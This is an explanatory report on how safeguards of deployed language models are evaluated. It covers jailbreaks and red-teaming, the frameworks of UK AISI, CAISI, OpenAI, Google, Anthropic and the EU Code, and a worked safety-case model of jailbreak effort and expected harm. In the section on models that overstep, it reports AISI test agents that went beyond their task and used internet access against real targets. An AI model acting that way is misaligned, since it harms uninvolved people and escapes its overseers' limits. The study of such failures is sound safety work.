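# Are the safeguards on deployed language models adequate, and how do government evaluators judge them?

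## What safeguards are and who tests them

Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use of an AI model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter conversations automatically, control who gets an account and look for abuse afterwards. They do this because a capable model can give attackers skills they lack. Governments worry most about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, test leading models, often before release.

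Suppose a tester at one of these bodies takes a few hours to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a new model that gets past its safeguards, and the developer wants to release the model next week. Neither body licenses models, so the developer is the first to decide whether to go ahead. Knowing that the safeguards were broken in a few hours isn't enough to judge the risk. The jailbreak may unlock one specific behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or most of the harmful requests in a whole domain (a universal jailbreak). The answers may be very useful to an attacker or barely useful, and other barriers may still stand. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, starts by observing that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

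### One request through the layers

A user might ask a model for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. Companies arrange their safeguards differently, but they usually handle such a request roughly as follows.

Users need an account, and the type of account can determine which safeguards apply. A developer may loosen the limits for vetted security firms or biologists and keep them tight for everyone else. OpenAI takes this approach with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, the company said the public version has stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber help and that wider access requires extra vetting. Account checks miss people who intend harm but have clean records or use someone else's account.

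An input classifier, a smaller automated system, then checks the request by scoring its text for signs of harm and blocks it if the score is too high. The classifier works less well when the wording of a request does not reveal its purpose. A consultant whom the hospital has hired to test its defences would type much the same words as a criminal, so a setting strict enough to stop the criminal is likely to block the consultant too. Because of this trade-off, *Towards a Common Standard* recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless prompts, alongside how well they resist attack.

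Refusal training applies to requests that reach the model. The developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests so that it declines them. This makes refusal likely but not certain, and it is least dependable when the request could be innocent. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI, a data and testing company, put 600 chemistry questions with both good and bad uses to roughly 30 models. The models answered most of the questions they flagged as possibly dual-use. This alone doesn't show that the safeguards failed, since a question about synthesising a protein can come from a student or a drug company. It is more concerning that the researchers expected refusals to rise with a question's risk and fall with its benefit, but found no such relation.

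An output classifier checks a model's answer and can cut it off. It may catch harmful answers that refusal training didn't prevent. It is less reliable when an answer looks harmless by itself but gives someone the last piece of information they need to do harm.

Monitoring takes place after the model has replied. Automated tools and staff search the records for accounts whose overall activity is more worrying than any single message. Because the user already has the answer by then, monitoring works better against people who need the model's help for weeks than against someone who needs one reply. The developer can ban an account it catches, but the person behind it may open another.

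UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts these measures into three types by what they do. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, prevent users who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep attackers off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective over time. The scheme does not cover security against theft of the model. It also fits poorly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer has no control over the copies.

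According to *Towards a Common Standard*, current evaluations look mostly at safeguards around the model itself and leave out much of the rest, including access controls and monitoring after release. So a report that a tester broke the safeguards in a few hours usually means that the tester got past refusal training and the classifiers. It seldom shows whether the developer's staff would have noticed a real attacker.

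### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. Evaluators often run it with the classifiers off, or on a "helpful-only" version that the developer has not trained to refuse, to find the most harmful help an attacker could get. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the system the public will use. The main method is red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would.

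News reports can easily confuse the two, as a UK AISI test from December 2026 shows. The institute worked with security experts to build a simulated company network, Zero Energy, without deliberately adding a way in. It then told OpenAI's models to take administrative control of the research part of the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

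The test does not show that anyone with $168 and a subscription can break into a well-defended firm. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. There were also no human defenders, the network was small, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. The test does show that if the safeguards on these models fail completely, an attacker gets a tool that can find its own way through a carefully built network. On this evidence, an equally complete jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol would be less useful to an attacker.

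The result of a safeguard test applies only to the configuration tested. A developer can change its classifiers between the test and the launch, or sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers. *Towards a Common Standard* therefore recommends that developers report on each major deployment separately rather than once per model.

### Misuse by people, and models that overstep

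The discussion so far assumes a person with bad intentions, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had gone beyond their assigned task in one of its cyber tests and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the testers had given the agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, and that in a small number of runs the agents used it against real targets.

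A classifier that blocks malicious users would not have helped here, because the user was a government evaluator with a legitimate purpose. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work. Some of these measures, especially monitoring, resemble safeguards against misuse, but they address a different risk, that the model will go beyond its instructions, whoever gives them.

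UK AISI tests misuse, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards separately, and it helps to separate its public warnings in the same way. In November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter was mainly about whether people can oversee and control AI, and it did not assess whether a particular company's classifiers block criminal use.

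### UK AISI and CAISI

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the government's science and technology department, and its staff test models before and after release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published after its first year, lists the access it wants: the helpful-only version of a model as well as the public version, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. With both versions, the same team can test capabilities and safeguards.

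Time also limits testing. The institute planned for light automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks for the whole process including a report, and for deep assessments with expert red-teaming that take several weeks. Developers do not always allow enough time for a deep assessment. Testers can show that a jailbreak exists by finding one, even in a short test, but if they find none, they may only have needed more time.

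The institute gives companies findings but does not certify their models. AISI judged the science too young for an outside evaluator to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) says the findings help companies strengthen their safeguards and decide about deployment. Companies take part by agreement and can stop. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two firms might not submit new models. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for firmer control of AI two months later, he still only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

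CAISI also began in 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying of the models CAISI would check, "we're not going to regulate it". By October 2026 the unit had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it signed its current round of testing agreements as CAISI.

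Those agreements cover most of the big American developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and notes that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. That is the right access for testing capabilities, but the total doesn't show how many of the evaluations tested safeguards.

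The American unit is also the weaker institution. It has no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) pointed out. An Associated Press report in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Outsiders now learn what it finds in a new American model only if the developer tells them.

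### Four meanings of "sufficient"

UK AISI advises developers to start by writing down what their safeguards must achieve and against which attackers. A developer can take this requirement from its own safety framework, but it still has to decide what "sufficient" means. At least four definitions are possible, and a model that a tester broke in a few hours can pass under one and fail under another.

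The most complete claim about safeguards is that residual risk, the risk that remains with them in place, stays below a stated level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year make a serious attempt to misuse a model, 1 in 100 gets past the safeguards, and 1 in 50 of those then carries out an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The model adds 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years, and the developer releases it if that is below the ceiling it set beforehand. Safeguard tests help estimate the chance of getting past the safeguards, and capability tests help estimate what follows. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, for safeguards against misuse. The share of people who get past the safeguards and then carry out an additional attack is the hardest number to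 estimate, because for biological weapons there is no series of past cases to base it on.

A developer can instead ask how much more the model helps an attacker than other available tools do, a difference evaluators call uplift. If the tester's jailbreak produces only an explanation that a web search also turns up, the safeguards have failed but nobody is worse off. UK AISI measures uplift by giving people tasks with and without a model's help, which is slow, and the Zero Energy test did not measure it for human attackers. Uplift also shrinks as freely available tools improve. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than through most of 2025. A developer that relies on this standard may relax its safeguards each time those tools improve, even though the danger to everyone else has grown.

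Safeguards can also count as sufficient if they take a long time to break. A developer might require that skilled testers need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and a model would clearly fail if they found one in a few hours. This is the easiest standard to measure, but the time depends on who the testers are and what access they have. And if the first attacker publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating that work until the developer blocks it.

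The least demanding standard is that the safeguards withstand known attacks. The developer blocks the tester's jailbreak, the tester retries it without success, and the release goes ahead on schedule. Every developer should do at least this much, and it can be done within a week. It doesn't protect against jailbreaks nobody has found yet, which is why AISI recommends regularly reassessing even safeguards that were robust at launch. If the first jailbreak took only a few hours to find, there is good reason to expect another.

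## Written standards for sufficient safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published rules for when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. All three have also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose Safety and Security chapter covers the same decision. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. Each company that launches a model in Europe has therefore committed to follow both its own rules and the Code.

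Three of the four texts make release depend on residual risk, and Anthropic's did too until February 2026. They differ mostly in how much a developer must commit to before seeing the test results.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical in cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

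OpenAI promises not to deploy such models "until we’ve built safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework defines how large the harm must be but sets no limit on its probability. For Critical models, OpenAI must also halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the 2025 text doesn't specify any.

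OpenAI presents the evidence in two documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The Safeguards Report was new in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Outside testers examine the most capable models before a public launch but cannot veto the launch.

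OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite these rules. It had found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Six weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and said that a framework to codify the new practices was still being developed. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include no new Preparedness Framework.

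On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its current practice from training to launch. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel the release. These additions mostly concern models that overstep their instructions. The 2025 wording still appears to govern misuse after release as of December 2026.

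OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU Code and a Californian transparency law. When announcing it, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework and adds provisions such as incident reporting, so it doesn't define "sufficiently" either.

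### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. In biology, for instance, the level concerns a model giving people with modest resources enough help to do additional harm on a severe scale.

When a model reaches such a level, Google has to write a safety case. Google DeepMind (2025) described the procedure when it introduced version 2.0 that February. Staff test and improve a set of safeguards, then argue in writing that the risks "have been minimised to an acceptable level". The model can go on general release only if a corporate governance body reviews and approves the argument. Staff keep reviewing the safeguards and the safety case after launch.

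Google's procedure is firmer than OpenAI's in one respect, because someone has to make a connected argument that a reviewer can reject. But the reviewer works for the company, and Google's stated rule applies to general availability, so the company could still do a limited launch to selected customers before the safety case is approved.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 added a further set of Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. On its *Frontier safety* page, the company promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", so it mostly chooses when to ask them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, judged the update an improvement but called its new governance section thin.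 It found that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European text's safety chapter applies to models based on how much computation their training took, rather than on whether they have shown a dangerous ability. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks", which the EU currently presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold covered every frontier model in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). A developer can't avoid the assessment by concluding early on that its model isn't dangerous.

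The central rule, Commitment 4 (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), requires signatories to specify their criteria for accepting a risk, determine whether each risk from the model is acceptable, and decide "whether or not to proceed" on that basis. Commitment 5 requires them to put safeguards in place throughout the model's life "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable".

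Just before a release, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the developer compares each risk with tiers it set in advance, works out how far its safeguards reduce the risk, and adds a safety margin for gaps in the tests and for the chance that safeguards fail. The margin matters a good deal for jailbreaks. Without it, safeguards that only just bring a risk down to its ceiling are no longer enough once a tester shows that people can get around them.

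Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer whose model poses an unacceptable risk can hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards, and must assess the risk again before going on.

Of these standards, the EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators the strongest position. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that signatories must have independent external evaluators test their models unless they can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that they couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Even so, the evaluator only supplies evidence for the developer's decision, though the European Commission can enforce the AI Act, which underlies the Code.

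### Anthropic's policy and the pledge to pause

Anthropic used to make the clearest promise of the four. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". It divided those measures into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, which were stricter for more capable models.

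For misuse, the policy also required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the required measures in place before a model reached the next level.

Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that last commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some demanding measures became "industry-wide recommendations", which Anthropic thinks every developer should follow but doesn't promise to follow alone. One example is Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model against theft. GovAI also stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The new version changed the promise about future models that need safeguards nobody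 has built yet.

Anthropic kept part of its pledge to pause, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one company may make things worse. If Anthropic stops and less careful rivals carry on, those rivals will build the most advanced models, and Anthropic will have less influence on how the field handles them. The staff member who led the rewrite gave a second reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum: some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. The staff member also concedes that readers could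 easily have taken the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Critics rejected the claim that the old policy had merely given a wrong impression. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, the policy "could have said that directly". The commenter considered the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive.

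The critics are right that Anthropic's original promise, to keep risks below acceptable levels and pause if the measures weren't ready, made no exception for competition. The company's argument about rivals may still be correct, but it supports making a different promise. The original promise was valuable mainly because it would bind the company when competition was fierce, and the new condition releases the company in that situation.

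Instead of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. It has kept capability thresholds, such as the one between help with known biological weapons and help with novel ones. According to Anthropic's change log, since version 3.2 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These reviewers can embarrass the company publicly, but they have no power to stop a release.

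Anthropic has since paused without a pledge to do so. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing these decisions, Amodei (2026) wrote that misuse depends on "what safeguards its developers put in place, and how they test them" and called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. The company called the training delay proactive and said no particular safety or security risk had prompted it.

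That counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the pledge to avoid ever having to stop. But outsiders have still lost a way to predict when the company would stop and to hold it to account if it didn't. A policy framework on the pace of AI development may help. Anthropic plans to publish it by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

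The table sets out the rules in force in December 2026.

| Text | Trigger | Standard for release | Who decides | Role of outside evaluators | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2 | High or Critical ability | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Chief executive; the board can reverse | Test the most capable models | No deployment; at Critical, no further development |
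| Google: Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Critical Capability Level | Risks "minimised to an acceptable level" | Corporate governance body | Take part "where required or appropriate" | No general release |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Capability thresholds, alongside company-wide Risk Reports | Overall assessment of risk | Anthropic's leadership | Review some Risk Reports | Pause only under conditions that depend on competitors |
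| Samwald and colleagues: EU Code, safety chapter | More than 10^25 training operations | Risks "acceptable" by criteria set in advance | The developer | Must test, with two exemptions | Hold back, restrict, withdraw or strengthen, then reassess |

### What the texts mean by "sufficient"

Of the four meanings of "sufficient", residual risk best fits all these texts. A residual-risk standard needs an upper limit on risk, but none of the texts gives one as a number. The terms "sufficiently", "acceptable" and "appropriate" each leave the developer to decide how much risk is too much.

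*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, approved of the kinds of misuse safeguards on the list but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The critique is more convincing. The framework describes which safeguards OpenAI might use and what sort of evidence it would collect, but two honest people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the model had passed, and the text gives no way to resolve the disagreement.

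The EU Code also lets the developer set the ceiling, but requires it to write down and justify its criteria before the assessment. This is close to UK AISI's advice to state the safeguard requirement first. A company can still choose a lenient criterion, but it can't so easily do so after learning that a tester broke its safeguards. A regulator can also compare the criterion with the decision.

The standards use uplift mainly in their thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, so a model can't drop below the threshold just because freely available tools have improved.

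However, The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. The reasoning is that blocking a request in ChatGPT protects nobody if criminals can get the same help from a rival model without safeguards. This can be true of a particular request, but as a general rule it lets the least careful developer lower everyone's standards, since each company can say that relaxing its own safeguards added nothing to a danger somebody else had created. Anthropic's condition about competitors has a similar weakness, although it concerns pausing rather than the strength of a safeguard.

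No text sets a minimum time that safeguards must withstand attack. The Code comes closest by requiring safeguards to be robust against attacks such as jailbreaking, but it doesn't specify a number of hours or describe the attacker. A developer could specify both in its own criteria. No text treats resistance to known attacks as enough by itself.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed that every developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass successive capability thresholds, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour. Common standards would at least keep a company from losing customers because it was careful. The proposal is not in force, and it does not specify how to measure whether safeguards are "sufficient".

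Outside assessors could make it harder for developers to interpret the existing wording loosely. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study the behaviour of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get deep access to internal models and systems and that public reports will follow. They will first examine whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect this. None of the assignments ITPro lists involves trying to break the safeguards against criminal users.

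### A universal jailbreak in six hours

Suppose a model has crossed the biology threshold in all three company frameworks. After six hours, outside testers find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. The developer blocks it the next day, the testers retry it without success, and the launch is six days away.

All four texts would allow the release, though none of them on the strength of the patch alone.

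OpenAI would have to conclude that the remaining safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. It could point out that the jailbreak got past refusal training and the classifiers but not the rest. According to 日本時事新聞, the company also has AI agents and staff look for misuse across several accounts after release, and it reserves some of its models' strongest abilities for vetted users. The Safety Advisory Group could accept or reject this argument, and either decision would be consistent with the framework.

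The invented example from earlier shows how much depends on monitoring. In it, 1 in 100 would-be attackers got past the safeguards, and the model added 0.2 attacks a year. If jailbreaks of this kind let 1 in 10 people through instead, the figure rises to 2 attacks a year. If monitoring then stops nine out of ten of those people in time, the figure falls back to 0.2, but the six-hour result is the same with or without monitoring.

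The AI Lab Watch critique offers a reason to be less worried about this. A developer that serves a model through its own systems can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably happen, and be noticed, before anything large. This argument is reasonable for most cybercrime, where attackers make many attempts and victims complain. It is weaker for biological weapons, because the first misuse that anybody notices could be a catastrophe, and withdrawing the model wouldn't take back the answers it had already given.

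Google would need a new or at least revised safety case, because it presumably claimed in the old one that such a jailbreak was hard to find. The governance body might refuse to approve the new case, but if it did approve it, even within the week, Google would have fully complied with its framework.

Anthropic's obligations depend on which version of its policy applies. Under the 2025 version, the company would have had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help. A universal jailbreak found after six hours is strong evidence against that, and one day of patching does little to change this. Anthropic could have argued that its other defences compensated for the weakness, but if it couldn't show this, it had promised to withhold the model. Under version 3.4, it would weigh the jailbreak in its assessment of overall risk and could then release the model. The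 trust could request an outside review, but that might well appear after the launch.

The EU Code could be the strictest of the four or hardly stricter than the others, depending on the criteria the developer wrote beforehand. If those criteria required that skilled testers need at least 100 hours to jailbreak the model, the model has failed, and the developer can't proceed until a new assessment shows otherwise. If they only described broad levels of danger, the developer can argue that the patched model is still within the acceptable tier. It would still have to explain how its safety margin allows for the next jailbreak, which would be hard to do honestly after testers succeeded so quickly.

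More testing would settle much of this. If the patch fixed one jailbreak and left the system otherwise as weak as before, testers should find a new one about every six hours. Assuming a constant rate, they would still have a 37% chance of finding nothing in another six hours of work, so the developer would learn very little from an unsuccessful search. After 24 hours of work, that chance falls to about 2%, so finding nothing would be good evidence that the patch had done more than fix one jailbreak. To show with 95% confidence that the average time to a jailbreak exceeds 100 hours, testers would need about 300 hours without a success, and more than that to match the 2%. A team of eight could do the 24-hour search in a morning. The 300-hour search would take them about a week and delay the launch.

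## A worked safety case and the limits of testing

After a week of red-teaming, a developer may know how many hours it took to get past its safeguards, but it still has to decide whether that is long enough. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, proposes a five-step procedure for this and comes with a template of questions for developers. That May, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applied the steps to an imaginary company, from the threats it faces to the written argument for release. Three of the paper's six authors worked at AISI.

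### The five steps

A developer begins by stating what its safeguards must do. It can base this requirement on its usage policy. For example, if the policy bans using the model for malicious cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The developer then lists its safeguards. AISI accepts that not everyone involved needs to see every detail, since some are commercial secrets.

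The third step is to collect evidence. Red-teamers can attack the whole system or one part of it. The developer can also run fixed sets of known harmful requests, or use other AI systems to search for weaknesses. AISI wants outsiders to gather the evidence or to check what the developer has gathered. The fourth step is to plan for repeating the assessment after release.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI would like developers to show this justification to outsiders for criticism and perhaps publish a redacted version.

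The last step is the hardest because no safeguard can meet a literal requirement to "prevent" misuse. Someone will eventually get through, so a developer needs a requirement that allows for some failures and a way to tell whether test results satisfy it. Clymer and colleagues supply both by expressing the requirement as a limit on expected harm.

### Measuring the effort

Capability tests have shown that the imaginary company's model, with its safeguards off, could help an amateur cause large-scale harm, so the company can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. It has to show that with safeguards on, the model adds less expected harm than a threshold T, which might be a number of deaths per year.

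Clymer and colleagues define the attacker narrowly, as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person works on it for more than two weeks. The company must also argue that its model can't raise risk above the threshold in any other way, for instance by helping trained scientists.

Experts in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what someone carrying out the threat would need to know. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order. The company grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against hours spent.

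Account bans would interrupt the test, so the company measures their effect separately. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

Every 24 hours, the company patches the jailbreaks it has found by retraining its classifiers and its model on them. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before any patch arrived, but an amateur attacker would spend most of each day on other work. During the test, the company therefore also patches whenever a tester has obtained three answers, which the experts consider the most an amateur could use in a day.

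With this method, the company expects testers to jailbreak the model sometimes and measures how much work it takes. A successful jailbreak doesn't automatically mean the model has failed.

### From effort to expected harm

The uplift model is the part of the argument that turns hours into harm. Let a be the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, and p(t) the chance that an amateur succeeds after working for a time t. Amateurs differ in how long they are willing to work, and f(t) describes how common each length of time is. The expected damage per year is

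R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The company calculates R once for a world without its model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference, called the uplift, must stay below T.

To find p(t) for the safeguarded model, experts first estimate it for a model that answers everything. They also estimate Q, the number of requests an amateur would make per day. The red-team curves give E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Then

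p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unlocked(r/Q)

The safeguards delay attackers without changing what they eventually learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amateur needs 60 answers and makes three useful requests a day. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 20 days. If getting the requests past the safeguards adds 30 days, it takes 50. If half of all amateurs would keep going for 20 days but only a tenth would for 50, the delay stops four out of five of those who would otherwise have got all 60 answers.

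Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this model and admit that some are false, but they think a developer can choose the numbers so that the errors overstate the risk. One assumption is that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. This leaves out people who would never have made an attempt without the AI model's help, unless the developer raises its estimate of the number of attempts to include them.

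### After release

After a model's public launch, far more people look for jailbreaks. Most mean no harm, but they may post what they find where an attacker can see it. The imaginary company therefore commits to three policies. It won't release a model whose estimated risk exceeds T. Its red team keeps working after the launch, for months if necessary, and may search social media or buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker would. If the estimate rises towards T, the company strengthens the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the model.

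Clymer and colleagues checked the one-month limit with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because amateurs needed a long time to finish their attempts even with full help. A company that responded within one month would therefore have acted in time.

The paper describes the month as arbitrary, and the right length depends heavily on the type of attack. A month is too long if a jailbroken model lets someone do great damage in a few days, and the paper leaves open how to handle such fast threats. The method therefore suits biological weapons, which take an amateur a long time to make, better than cyberattacks, where one working attack tool may be enough.

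The safety case is an outline of claims, each followed by its evidence. Some of this evidence is concrete. For example, the company can support the claim that testers are better than real amateurs by citing the testers' qualifications, their pay for successful attacks and their access to information. For several other claims, including that the requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are cautious, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment".

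### An invented example

A simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how the parts combine. Suppose 100 people a year would try to misuse a model, and a fully unlocked model would raise each person's chance of success by 2 percentage points. The safeguards make all but five of them give up, so the model adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 successes a year. Then someone publishes a jailbreak, and 80% persist for as long as it works.

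| What happens during the year | Added successes |
|---|---|
| The safeguards hold throughout | 0.10 |
| The jailbreak works all year | 1.60 |
| The developer fixes it after 7 days | 0.13 |
| The developer fixes it after 30 days | 0.22 |

If the developer had set its ceiling at 0.2, fixing a jailbreak within a week would keep the total under the ceiling, but fixing it after a month would not. With these numbers, the speed of the response matters more than whether anyone ever finds a jailbreak. Several jailbreaks could still push the total over the ceiling, since each week of open access adds about 0.03, and four such weeks in a year bring the total to about 0.22.

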